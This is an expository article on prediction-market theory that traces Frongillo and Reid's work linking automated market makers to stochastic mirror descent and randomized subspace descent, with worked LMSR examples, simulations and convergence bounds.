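# Rafael Frongillo and Mark Reid on prediction markets as stochastic optimization

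## Before 2012: automated market makers and the meaning of a price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as an election, and a contract's price is commonly read as a probability. In 2012 Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid showed in *Interpreting prediction markets* that when traders with randomly drawn beliefs trade one at a time with an automated market maker, the price can follow exactly the steps of a known optimization algorithm. Three years later Frongillo and Reid extended the idea to trade among risk-averse agents and proved how fast such trade converges. Both papers grew out of an unresolved disagreement among economists about which feature of the traders' beliefs, if any, the price measures.

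### Securities, cost functions and liquidity

A security is a contract that pays a set amount depending on which outcome occurs, here usually $1 or nothing. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and cares only about average profit will buy the "$1 if she wins" security at any price below $0.60 and sell it at any price above. On an ordinary exchange, this person has to find somebody willing to take the other side. An automated market maker always quotes prices and takes the other side of every trade.

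The market maker keeps a list s of the number of shares of each security that traders hold in total, together with a cost function C. A trader who wants a bundle r (negative entries are sales) pays

C(s + r) − C(s).

The price of a very small amount of security i is the rate at which C rises with sᵢ, so the current prices form the gradient of C, written ∇C(s).

*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2010) derives the form of the cost function from conditions that any sensible market should meet. The first is that a trader can never change the total charge by splitting an order into parts, which implies that every charge is the difference between two values of some function C. The paper then adds four more conditions: prices always exist, buying a bundle never lowers its price, no bundle guarantees a profit, and traders can move the prices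 to match any belief. Under these conditions, C must be convex (it curves upward), and the reachable prices must be exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs. For a full set of $1-or-nothing securities, one per outcome, this means that prices are never negative and sum to 1, like probabilities. The result also covers more unusual markets, such as one that uses only three securities, one for each coordinate of the landing point, to forecast where a falling satellite will land.

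The best-known cost function is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised:

C(s) = b ln(Σ exp(sᵢ/b)), with prices πᵢ = exp(sᵢ/b) / Σ exp(sⱼ/b).

Take two outcomes and no shares sold, so that both prices are 0.50, and let a trader buy 10 shares of the first security.

| | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for 10 shares | $6.20 | $5.12 |
| Price after the trade | 0.731 | 0.525 |
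| Most the market maker can lose | $6.93 | $69.31 |

At a constant price of 0.50, the shares would have cost $5.00. The trader pays more because the price rises during the purchase, and it rises much faster when b is small. The rule gets its name from an equivalent description, in which a trader who moves the price of the outcome that later occurs from π to π′ earns b ln(π′/π). With b = 10, the trader earns 10 ln(0.731/0.50), or $3.80, which equals the $10 payoff minus the $6.20 charge.

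The number b is the liquidity parameter. Frongillo and colleagues add one to any cost function by defining C_b(s) = bC(s/b). The price under C_b at s then equals the price under C at s/b, so if b is ten times as large, a trade must be ten times as large to have the same effect on the price. At b = 100, a trader must buy 100 shares, for about $62, to bring the price to 0.731. A larger b also exposes whoever runs the market to a larger loss. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give the worst-case loss of an LMSR that starts from equal prices on N outcomes as b ln N, the formula used in the last row of the table. Abernethy and colleagues proved that for every market maker in the class they study, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the depth of the market.

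### The dispute over interpretation

None of this machinery settles what an observer may infer from a price of 0.75. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, complained that researchers had been vague on the point, and worked out a simple case. His traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they maximize expected profit and ignore risk. They take the price as given, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Anyone whose probability for the event exceeds the price π puts the whole budget into the contract; everyone else puts it into the opposite contract, which costs 1 − π. Each dollar entering the market creates one contract of each kind, so the buyers of the first contract must supply exactly the fraction π of the money. The equilibrium price therefore solves

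π = the share of traders whose belief is above π.

This is an odd statistic because it can stay the same when traders' beliefs change. Suppose that a fifth of the traders put the probability at 0.95 and the rest put it at 0.10. The price is 0.20, while the mean belief (the average of the traders' probabilities) is 0.27. If the first group lowers its probability to 0.40, the mean belief falls to 0.16, but the price stays at 0.20 because each trader's probability is still on the same side of it.

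Manski showed that a price of π only bounds the traders' mean belief, which can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², an interval centered on the price. In early October 2002, a security that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003 traded at $0.75. Under Manski's assumptions, three quarters of the traders thought the probability was higher than 0.75, and their mean belief could have been anything from about 0.56 to 0.94. The range is narrow for prices near 0 or 1 and widest at 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Letting traders revise their beliefs part of the way toward the price does not change the result, because each trader's belief stays on the same side of the price.

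Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the trouble comes from risk neutrality, which makes people bet everything on the slightest disagreement. They gave their traders logarithmic utility instead. A trader of this sort, known as a Kelly bettor, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and with wealth W and belief p demands

W(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

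shares, a negative number being a sale. Demand now grows in a straight line with the gap between belief and price. Add it up over all traders, set the total to zero, and if wealth and belief are independent the solution is π = mean belief. In the two-group example the price would be 0.27 and would fall to 0.16 when the optimists cooled. If wealth and belief are related, the price is an average that weights each belief by the wealth behind it. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same wealth-weighted average and followed how wealth then passes between such bettors over a sequence of markets.

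The price equals the mean belief exactly only under particular assumptions, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz mostly studied how far the two differ under others. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and tried other attitudes to risk, the price usually stayed within a percentage point of the mean belief, with larger gaps for risk-neutral traders. Traders who took more risk than Kelly bettors moved prices toward 0.50, and more cautious traders moved them toward 0 or 1. Doubling the spread of beliefs enlarged the errors. They also examined the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush traded at $0.55, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Every combination of utility and belief distribution that they fitted to those two figures put the mean belief close to the price. Steven Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion,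 Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, written at about the same time, likewise traced Manski's result to its assumptions about risk and the distribution of beliefs.

The two sides' results are mathematically compatible, but they disagree about which assumptions resemble real traders. Manski had warned that his formula would change if traders were risk-averse or if their budgets and beliefs were related. The reply seems persuasive when traders disagree moderately. It is weaker when they split into two groups with very different beliefs, where Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that the gap may be larger.

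Both analyses concern a Walrasian equilibrium, the fixed price at which the traders' total demand is zero. A market with an automated market maker may never reach this equilibrium, because traders arrive one at a time and each purchase changes the price for the next. The order in which they arrive can matter a great deal. A risk-neutral trader with enough money keeps trading until the price equals their belief, so if two such traders have beliefs of 0.30 and 0.90, the final price is the belief of whoever came last.

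*When do markets with simple agents fail?* (2010), by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, studies this setting, with simple traders meeting the market maker in sequence. As Frongillo and colleagues describe it, the result covers two outcomes and risk-neutral traders, and relates the random process to the equilibrium price when each trader's wealth is small. To see why, suppose every arrival has a tiny budget y. A trader whose belief is above the price π buys y/π shares of the contract, and a trader whose belief is below it buys y/(1 − π) shares of the opposite contract. If a share A of the traders is above the price, these purchases cancel on average when A/π = (1 − A)/(1 − π), that is, when A = π. Manski's equation is therefore also the condition for a stationary point, the price from which the expected change in the next trade is zero. The actual price still moves with every arrival, and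 this calculation does not determine how far it is from the stationary point at any given moment.

### From gradient descent to mirror descent

Algorithms that take random steps around a target are familiar in optimization. To find the lowest point of a function f, gradient descent starts somewhere and repeatedly moves downhill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ),

where η is the step size. If f is an average over many cases, the stochastic version saves labour by computing each step from one case drawn at random. Let f(x) be the average of ½(x − p)² over a population of beliefs p, so that its minimum is the mean belief. A step that draws p moves x to x + η(p − x). From x = 0.50, with p = 0.90 and η = 0.1, the next value is 0.54. While η stays fixed and people disagree, x never comes to rest, though it tends to hover around the mean.

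Plain gradient steps treat all directions alike. This works poorly for probabilities because a long step can move one below 0 or above 1. Mirror descent measures steps in different coordinates and uses two ideas from convex analysis.

The convex conjugate of a convex function R maps s to the maximum of x·s − R(x) over all permitted x. Abernethy and colleagues build a market maker by choosing a strictly convex R on the set of allowed prices and taking C to be its conjugate. The x that achieves the maximum is the current price vector. For the LMSR, R(π) = b Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, which is −b times the entropy. The conjugate thus links a description of the market in shares to one in prices. With two outcomes, s₁ − s₂ = b ln(π₁/π₂), so buying shares in an outcome adds to the logarithm of its odds.

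The Bregman divergence measures how far x is from y by the amount that R curves between them:

D_R(x, y) = R(x) − R(y) − ∇R(y)·(x − y).

The Bregman divergence is zero when x = y and never negative. When R is half the squared length of x, it equals half the squared distance between x and y. When R is the negative entropy, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is also part of what a market maker charges for every trade. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) splits the charge C(s + r) − C(s) into the current price times the number of shares, plus a "fee" equal to the Bregman divergence of C between the new and old positions. In the example above, the fee on 10 shares is $1.20 when b = 10 and about 12 cents when b = 100.

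Mirror descent chooses as its next point the x that minimizes

η x·g + D_R(x, xₜ),

where g is the gradient at xₜ, or a noisy estimate of it in the stochastic version. The first term rewards movement downhill and the second penalizes straying far from xₜ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

∇R(xₜ₊₁) = ∇R(xₜ) − ηg.

Mirror descent translates the current point into the coordinates that R defines, takes an ordinary gradient step there, and translates the result back. When R is half the squared length, the translation changes nothing, so the method is ordinary gradient descent. When R is the negative entropy, the step multiplies each probability by exp(−ηgᵢ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Starting from (0.50, 0.50) with ηg = (−1, 0), the first probability becomes e/(e + 1) = 0.731, the same price that the LMSR reached after the 10-share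 purchase at b = 10. Frongillo and colleagues later formalized this resemblance as a theorem.

### Market makers as learning algorithms

Chen and Vaughan had already connected market makers to a neighbouring family of algorithms. In the problem they considered, a learner spreads weights over N experts in each of T rounds, each expert then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner suffers the weighted average. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. Putting all weight on the expert with the best record so far can go badly wrong. If two experts lose (½, 0) in the first round and then alternate (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and so on, the current leader is the one that loses every time. Follow-the-regularized-leader cures this instability by choosing the weights w that minimize

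w·L + R(w)/ε,

where L lists the experts' cumulative losses, ε is a tuning parameter, and the convex function R, the regularizer, keeps the weights from jumping.

In the translation to markets, outcomes take the place of experts, prices take the place of weights, and a loss ℓ on an expert becomes a sale of εℓ shares of the matching security. After losses L, the share list is s = −εL. The market maker's prices maximize π·s − R(π), which for this s is the same as minimizing π·L + R(π)/ε. Every market maker with a convex cost function is therefore a follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm, with the conjugate of its cost function as the regularizer. The LMSR corresponds to the Weighted Majority algorithm, and a market maker based on the quadratic scoring rule corresponds to online gradient descent.

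The market maker's guarantees also carry over to the matching algorithm. If the market maker can lose at most B, and φ bounds how quickly its prices respond to trades, then the algorithm's regret over T rounds is at most √(2BφT). For the LMSR, B = b ln N and φ = 2/b, so the liquidity parameter b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). With two outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167, or less than 0.017 per round.

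Chen and Vaughan suggested that this helps to explain why prediction markets forecast well, since the market maker learns a distribution by treating trades as training data. The explanation is attractive but incomplete, because their bound does not establish whether the price lies near the traders' mean belief. The bound holds for any losses, even ones chosen by an adversary, so it applies whoever trades and for whatever reason. Relating the price to the mean belief requires a demand function, which specifies the bundle a trader with a given belief and wealth buys at the current prices, and some account of who arrives next. Chen and Vaughan did not model the traders, but Frongillo and colleagues did, by drawing each arriving trader's demand function at random from a fixed distribution.

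## 2012: the market maker as stochastic mirror descent

In the market that Frongillo and colleagues model, a new trader arrives in every round. The market maker posts a price πₜ, and chance picks the trader's demand function d from a fixed distribution, independently of everyone who came before. The trader buys the bundle d(πₜ) and leaves for good. If sₜ is the share list before the trade, the new price is

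πₜ₊₁ = ∇C(sₜ + d(πₜ)).

Traders' beliefs and wealth affect the price only through the demand function. The traders don't learn from the price or carry over shares from earlier rounds, so they disagree as much in round 2,000 as in round 1.

### From trades to gradient steps

The paper's Theorem 2 states when this process is mirror descent. Let the regularizer be C*, the convex conjugate of the cost function, whose gradient turns prices back into a share list. In terms of shares, a mirror descent step of size 1 with noisy gradient g is then

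sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − g,

while the market follows

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + d(πₜ).

The two rules are the same if g = −d(πₜ). So if every demand function is minus the gradient of some function F(π; d), trading is exactly stochastic mirror descent on f(π), the average of F over the population of traders.

With two outcomes and one price to track, this condition is weak. Any continuous demand function is the slope of some function, and F is convex as long as demand falls when the price rises. The theorem is therefore close to a change of notation in a two-outcome market, and the interesting part is finding out what f is for plausible traders. With several securities the condition is stronger, because the price of security i must affect demand for security j exactly as the price of j affects demand for i.

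Frongillo and colleagues work this out for Kelly bettors. Someone with wealth W who buys r shares at a fixed price π ends up with W + (1 − π)r if the event occurs and W − πr if it does not. A Kelly bettor with belief p therefore maximizes

p ln(W + (1 − π)r) + (1 − p) ln(W − πr).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

p(1 − π) / (W + (1 − π)r) = (1 − p)π / (W − πr),

and solving for r gives the demand that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had used, W(p − π)/(π(1 − π)).

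The next task is to find a function of π whose slope is minus this demand. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between belief and price,

KL(p, π) = p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π)),

has slope −(p − π)/(π(1 − π)), so F is W · KL(p, π). (The printed proof contains sign slips that do not affect the result.) Write E for the average over traders. Apart from a constant,

f(π) = −E[Wp] ln π − E[W(1 − p)] ln(1 − π).

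Frongillo and colleagues assume that wealth and belief are independent, so E[Wp] is mean wealth times mean belief. Then f becomes mean wealth × KL(mean belief, π), which is smallest when the price π equals the mean belief. Without independence, the minimizer is E[Wp]/E[W], the wealth-weighted mean belief. In the earlier example with beliefs of 0.95 and 0.10, making each optimist twice as rich as each pessimist raises the minimizer from 0.27 to 0.38.

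For example, at a price of 0.50, a Kelly bettor with $1 and a belief of 0.786 demands 0.286/0.25 = 1.14 shares. In an LMSR, buying them adds 1.14/b to the log odds, so the price rises to 0.529 if b = 10 and to 0.758 if b = 1.

### Liquidity as an inverse step size

The liquidity parameter b acts as an inverse step size. The conjugate of C_b is b times the conjugate of C, so multiplying b by ten makes the penalty for moving the price ten times as large, as dividing the step size by ten would.

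The LMSR makes this especially easy to see. A small purchase of r shares moves the price by about π(1 − π)r/b. When a Kelly bettor makes the purchase, the factor π(1 − π) cancels against the denominator of the demand, leaving a price change of about

W(p − π)/b.

When W = 1, this is the rule x + η(p − x) from the earlier gradient descent example, with η = 1/b. The price is roughly a moving average of the traders' beliefs in which each old belief loses a fraction 1/b of its weight with every new trade. Once the starting price has little effect on the current price, the variance of the price is about the variance of beliefs divided by 2b − 1. At b = 10, the latest price is therefore about as informative as the average belief of 19 randomly chosen traders, even if thousands have traded.

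### The stationary point and the Walrasian equilibrium

The stationary point generally differs from the Walrasian equilibrium because the price responds nonlinearly to purchases. In the two-group example with $1 each, the equilibrium is 0.27, where an optimist buys 3.45 shares and a pessimist sells 0.86. Those demands average to zero. But at b = 1, the optimist would move the price to 0.921 and the pessimist would move it to 0.135, so the expected next price is 0.292 and the stationary point must lie above 0.27. It is about 0.294 at b = 1, 0.282 at b = 10 and 0.271 at b = 100.

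Theorem 1 proves that the stationary point tends to the Walrasian equilibrium as b grows without limit, so this gap closes in general. The proof multiplies the expected price change by b because the unscaled change would shrink to zero everywhere. When b is large, each trade covers a stretch of the price curve so short that it is almost straight, and the scaled change approaches the curve's slope times the average demand. The slope is positive, so the product is zero only where average demand is zero. The theorem covers any number of securities, provided that C is smooth and strictly convex and that the demands approach their fixed-price versions quickly and evenly as b grows. The abstract in the conference record for Frongillo and colleagues' paper omits these qualifications and states that the two prices are equal.

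Theorem 1 does not show that the price settles at the stationary point. Nor does it establish what distribution the price follows in the long run, a question the paper's introduction raises. Later work on ordinary stochastic gradient descent suggests an answer. In *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) proved that on strongly convex problems, the effect of the starting point fades quickly when the step size is fixed, and the method then oscillates forever around the mean of a stationary distribution. That mean usually differs from the true minimum by an amount proportional to the step size. Their result does not cover mirror descent, but the market should behave similarly, with an error proportional to 1/b.

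When b is small, the plain average of past prices tends to be slightly closer to 0.50 than the mean belief is. Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling*, note that the average gradient under the stationary distribution is zero. In the market the gradient is minus the demand, so purchases and sales must cancel over a long run. For Kelly bettors, this makes the mean belief equal to a weighted average of past prices, with weight 1/(π(1 − π)) on each price π, so prices near 0 and 1 count for more than they do in the plain average.

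### Averaging prices and raising b

Frongillo and colleagues recommend averaging the prices over the life of the market, since the price at any given moment may be "meaningless". Averaging helps because the last price is a moving average that reflects mostly the last few traders, while the average of T prices draws on nearly all T traders.

The formal support comes from Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Composite Objective Mirror Descent*. In the form that the 2012 paper borrows, the bound on how far the objective lies above its minimum after T steps is proportional to

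D²/(ηT) + G²η/(2σ).

Here D bounds the distance to the minimizer, G bounds the size of the gradients, and σ measures how strongly R curves. Short steps make the first term large because the price approaches the minimizer slowly, and long steps make the second term large because each trader moves the price a lot. The sum is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, and both terms then shrink like 1/√T. Duchi and colleagues use steps proportional to 1/√t at step t, so the user doesn't have to choose T in advance. Because η corresponds to 1/b, a market maker can do the same by raising b in proportion to √t. The 2012 paper states the bound for the last price, but Duchi and colleagues proved it for the average price, and the paper's text also applies it to the average.

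Under this rule, a market that starts at b = 10 reaches b = 100 at the 100th trade and b = 447 at the 2,000th. A two-outcome LMSR that ran at b = 447 from the start could lose up to $310, compared with $6.93 at b = 10. The operator must rescale the share count whenever b changes, because the price depends on s/b and would otherwise move toward 0.50.

The paper's criticism of the last price now needs some revision. Liu and Zhou (2023) proved in *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods* that with steps proportional to 1/√t, the final point of stochastic mirror descent has an expected error of order log T/√T, nearly as good as the average. A market maker who follows the square-root rule could therefore quote the last price with only a slightly weaker theoretical guarantee. With b fixed, the last price keeps fluctuating, so averaging still matters.

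### What the simulations found

Frongillo and colleagues first simulated bets on a biased coin that lands heads with probability q = 0.6. Each trader starts with a prior centered on a fair coin (a beta distribution with α = 0.5) and privately sees n = 6 flips. A trader who sees k heads believes the next flip has a (0.5 + k)/7 chance of heads. Five heads give 0.786, the belief in the worked trade above. The mean belief is 0.586, slightly below 0.6 because the prior pulls beliefs toward one half.

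In a typical run of 2,000 trades at b = 10, the price was well away from the mean belief after almost every trade, while the running average stayed close to it. This roughly matches the moving-average approximation, which predicts a standard deviation of about 0.039 for the latest price and 0.004 for the average of 2,000 prices, given that beliefs in this market have a standard deviation of 0.171.

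The other simulations took beliefs from a survey about the 2008 US presidential election, which Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) analyzed in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. The full data set holds nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people. Frongillo and colleagues used the estimates of who would win each of the 50 states as 50 separate belief distributions. For each state, they set up markets with nine values of b, from 1 to 50, and ran each market 20 times for 100 trades. Every trader had $1 and logarithmic utility, and every market opened at 0.50. The researchers compared how far the latest price and the running average were from the mean belief, using squared distance.

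The paper shows two states in detail:

| | State 9 | State 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean belief | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Variance of beliefs | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Result | Average far better at b = 1; at b = 10 the last price was better only early on | Advantage of averaging much smaller |

Across the 50 states, averaging worked best when b was low and opinions were spread out, and the last price was better where opinions were concentrated, as in State 11.

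Frongillo and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two states to the amount of disagreement, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because State 11's mean belief is also much farther from the opening price. At b = 10, each trade closes about a tenth of the price's remaining distance to the mean belief, so the opening price soon has little effect on the latest price. The average, however, still includes the early prices. After 100 trades in State 11, they alone make the average about 0.04 too low, which is more than the latest price's typical error of 0.03. In State 9, the early prices add an error of only 0.024 to the average, while the latest price's typical error is 0.046, so averaging is more accurate. Discarding the first few dozen trades before averaging would remove most of the error caused by the early prices.

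*Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014) describes the 2012 paper as using numerical evidence to show that markets can aggregate beliefs. That seems fair, because Corollary 1, the Kelly result, identifies the target exactly, but the claim that prices approach it depends on a bound taken from other work and on these simulations. The simulations combine real people's beliefs with invented trading behavior, so they cannot show whether actual traders bet this way.

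### Where the argument is weakest

The Kelly result combines two incompatible descriptions of a trade, as the paper itself acknowledges. Traders choose their bundle as if the price will stay fixed, but the market maker's price rises as they buy. A Kelly bettor who anticipated the rise would buy less. For the trader with $1 and a belief of 0.786 at a price of 0.50, the difference is small at b = 10 and large at b = 1:

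| | b = 10 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares demanded at a fixed price | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Price afterwards | 0.529 | 0.758 |
| Shares demanded if the trader anticipates the rise | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Price afterwards | 0.526 | 0.651 |

Frongillo and colleagues suggest reading the model as a market in which the price changes only after each trade. This restores consistency, but the market maker gives up the fee that normally protects it. Suppose that b = 1, the price is 0.05, and a Kelly bettor with $1 believes the probability is 0.95. The bettor demands 18.9 shares, which cost $0.95 at the fixed price but would cost $15.95 in an ordinary LMSR. The market maker therefore risks losing $18 on this one trade, whereas an ordinary two-outcome LMSR with b = 1 that opens at equal prices can never lose more than $0.69 in total. The equivalence with mirror descent on the KL objective is thus most plausible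 when b is large relative to traders' wealth, although averaging helps most when b is small.

The convergence bound also relies on Duchi and colleagues' assumption that the gradients and the Bregman divergence to the minimizer stay below fixed limits. Both limits can fail near a price of zero, where Kelly demand grows like 1/π and the LMSR's divergence grows without limit. They hold in the coin market because all beliefs lie between 0.071 and 0.929 and b = 10 is large enough to keep any trade from overshooting, so the price never leaves that range. A population that includes people who are certain of the outcome has no such guarantee. Lu (2017), in *"Relative-Continuity" for Non-Lipschitz Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, replaces the fixed limit on gradients with one that lets them grow where the regularizer curves steeply. This is still not enough for the LMSR, whose regularizer allows gradients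 to grow only like 1/√π near zero, more slowly than Kelly demand.

The workshop version by Frongillo and colleagues, dated June 22, 2012, treats only two-outcome markets, holds the price fixed during every trade, and reaches the Walrasian equilibrium by shrinking the traders' wealth toward zero instead of raising b. Its mirror descent theorem covers only Kelly bettors, and it has no survey simulations. The final paper generalizes both theorems. In June, Frongillo and colleagues wrote that the square-root rule "will" make the mean price converge to the mean belief, but in the final paper they wrote only that it "may".

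The workshop version also contains a caveat that the final paper omits. It cites earlier work showing that traders whose private signals are related in certain ways can gain by misleading others, and concludes that the results then apply only to myopic traders, who consider one trade at a time.

Frongillo and colleagues left open whether Theorem 1 covers traders who maximize an arbitrary utility function while the price moves. They proved that multiplying b by ten has the same effect on a trader's options as dividing everyone's wealth by ten, apart from a change of scale, and that the bundles a trader can afford without risking debt approach the fixed-price set as b grows. Both facts make the extension plausible. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, later proved convergence for a broad class of risk-averse traders, but in a different market, where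 a finite group of traders keeps returning to the market maker, still holding the shares from their earlier trades. These traders eventually run out of trades they want to make, so the price can settle even with b fixed.

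## 2014 and 2015: how fast trading reaches equilibrium

Two papers of 2014 replaced the 2012 model's series of new traders with a fixed group who keep returning with the shares they have bought, which allows the price to settle. Jinli Hu and Amos Storkey, in *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning*, and Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, worked out what the settled price would be. Neither paper showed that trading would reach that price, or how quickly. In 2015 Frongillo and Reid showed that it does, and how quickly, in *Convergence Analysis of Prediction Markets via Randomized Subspace Descent*.

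### Risk measures

Hu and Storkey describe each trader by a risk measure, a convex function ρ that gives the dollar value of the risk in a position. If one position pays at least as much as another in every outcome, it has no more risk. Adding $1 of cash to a position lowers its risk by exactly $1. Convexity means that the risk of a blend of two positions is at most the weighted average of their risks. Because risk is measured in dollars, different traders' risks can be added together, unlike their utilities.

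The standard example is entropic risk,

ρ(h) = b ln E[exp(−(payoff of h)/b)],

where h is the trader's holdings, E averages over the trader's own beliefs, and b is the trader's risk tolerance in dollars. Minimizing entropic risk is the same as maximizing expected exponential utility, a utility for money under which attitudes to risk do not change with wealth. For someone who gives an event a 90% chance and has b = 1, one share that pays $1 if the event occurs has a risk of −$0.84, so the share is worth $0.84 in cash to them. With b = 10 it is worth almost $0.90, its average payoff.

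A cost function is also a risk measure. A market maker that has sold the shares s owes whatever they pay, so its position is −s. For the LMSR, C(s) is the entropic risk of −s under equal probabilities, plus the constant b ln N, which cancels out of every charge. When the market maker sells another bundle r, the risk of its securities rises by C(s + r) − C(s). It receives exactly that amount in cash, which lowers its risk by the same amount, so its total risk is unchanged after every trade.

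### Why selfish trades lower the total risk

Suppose that a trader with holdings h is considering the bundle r. The charge comes out of the trader's cash, so the risk after the trade is

ρ(h + r) + C(s + r) − C(s).

The trader cannot change C(s). The best bundle for the trader therefore also minimizes ρ(h + r) + C(s + r), the joint risk of trader and market maker. Nobody else's holdings change, so a trader who cares only about their own position lowers the whole market's total risk,

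C(s) + ρ₁(h₁) + … + ρₙ(hₙ),

as far as one visit allows. Hu and Storkey proved that trading is a step-by-step minimization of this total. In optimization, the method is known as coordinate descent: it adjusts one variable, or one block of variables, while holding the others still. They also ran the correspondence in reverse and turned logistic regression, a standard method of classification, into a market where each trader deals in a single security and the holdings are the regression weights.

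Suppose an LMSR with b = 1 opens at 0.50, and two traders with entropic risk and a tolerance of 1 have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6. The 0.9 trader arrives first and buys 1.10 shares for $0.693. The shares are worth $0.916 to this trader, a gain of $0.223. The price stops at 0.75 rather than 0.9 because each share bought adds to the trader's exposure and makes the next one less attractive.

Abernethy and colleagues proved that such a purchase moves the market's log odds part of the way toward the trader's, and in this example exactly halfway. They also worked out what happens on later visits. A trader with tolerance bᵢ who already holds h shares behaves exactly like a newcomer whose log odds are lower by h/bᵢ. The 0.9 trader still believes 0.9 after the first purchase, but trades as a newcomer with a belief of 0.75 would. If the two traders take turns, the price closes in on 0.704:

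| Visit | Trader's belief | Shares bought | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.35 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.09 | 0.698 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.707 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.02 | 0.703 |

This "effective belief" makes it hard to infer opinions from trades, because an observer cannot tell a trader who has changed their mind from one who already has money at stake. The same arithmetic applies to stakes outside the market. Someone with a belief of 0.6 and a risk tolerance of 1 who stands to lose $1 if the event occurs will trade like a person with no stake and a belief of 0.80.

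### Surplus and efficient trades

Frongillo and Reid measure the distance from equilibrium by the surplus, the total risk that a group of agents could still remove by trading among themselves. A trade is efficient if it leaves the group with no surplus. They prove in Theorem 2 that an efficient trade always exists and that efficient trades differ only in cash payments between the agents. These payments don't change the total risk, because each one raises the payer's risk by as much as it lowers the recipient's.

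If the two traders in the example deal directly with each other, the efficient trade is for the 0.9 trader to buy 0.90 shares from the 0.6 trader. The buyer would pay up to $0.76 for them, and the seller would accept as little as $0.63. Any payment in that range is efficient, and the $0.13 difference is the surplus. After the trade, both traders value a small additional amount of the security at $0.786 per share. By Theorem 2, a trade is efficient exactly when everyone in the group ends with the same personal price. In a market with a market maker, the payment is not negotiable. The market maker's risk stays constant, so the trader gets the entire surplus.

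None of this requires a market maker, and Frongillo and Reid use a general trading network instead. In each round, a group of agents is picked at random from a fixed list of groups, and its members make an efficient trade. The usual prediction market is a star-shaped network, with the market maker at the center and each group made up of the market maker and one trader. A network is connected if a chain of overlapping groups links any two agents.

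Frongillo and Reid (2014), in *Risk Dynamics in Trade Networks*, a preprint of the same work, had already proved that all connected networks reach the same equilibrium prices from the same starting positions. When no group has any surplus left, the members of each group agree on a price. Overlapping groups must then agree with each other, so one price holds across the network. This also applies to a hierarchy of markets, in which each market maker also trades in the market above it. The structure of a connected network therefore does not affect what the final price measures, but it does affect how long the price takes to reach equilibrium and who profits during trading.

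### Randomized subspace descent

Trading only moves securities between agents, so one agent's holdings cannot change unless other agents' holdings change by the opposite amount. Ordinary coordinate descent, which updates one coordinate at a time, therefore does not quite fit these networks. Frongillo and Reid introduced randomized subspace descent, which at each step lowers the objective within one randomly chosen subspace. Here, each subspace contains all the trades that one group of agents could make.

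The algorithm draws a subspace i at random and updates

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (1/Lᵢ) Πᵢ∇F(xₜ).

The vector x lists everyone's holdings and F is the surplus. The matrix Πᵢ removes the part of the gradient that lies outside the subspace, and Lᵢ is an upper bound on how sharply F curves within the subspace.

The proof tracks Δₜ, the expected gap between F and its minimum after t steps. The limit on curvature guarantees that each step lowers F by an amount proportional to the squared slope in the chosen subspace. Since F is convex, it can be far above its minimum only if the slope is steep or the minimum is far away. Together these facts give

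Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ − Δₜ²/(2R²),

where R reflects the distance to the minimum. It follows that 1/Δ grows by at least 1/(2R²) in every round, so

Δₜ ≤ 2R²/t.

The definition of R needs a small correction. Frongillo and Reid use the distance to the furthest minimizer, which is infinite in a market because any transfer of cash turns one minimizer into another. Using the distance to the nearest minimizer fixes this, and the rest of the proof is unaffected.

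The bound also applies to trading because an efficient trade reaches the lowest point in its subspace, and so does at least as well as the gradient step. In any connected network of agents with smooth risk measures, the expected surplus after t rounds is at most a constant divided by t. At this rate, halving the surplus could require doubling the total number of rounds.

Convergence is much faster if the risk measures are also locally strongly convex, which means that near any position they curve upward at least as much as some quadratic function in every direction except cash. The surplus then shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per round on average. Entropic risk is locally strongly convex. In the table above, every visit halves the remaining distance in log odds, which cuts the surplus to about a quarter.

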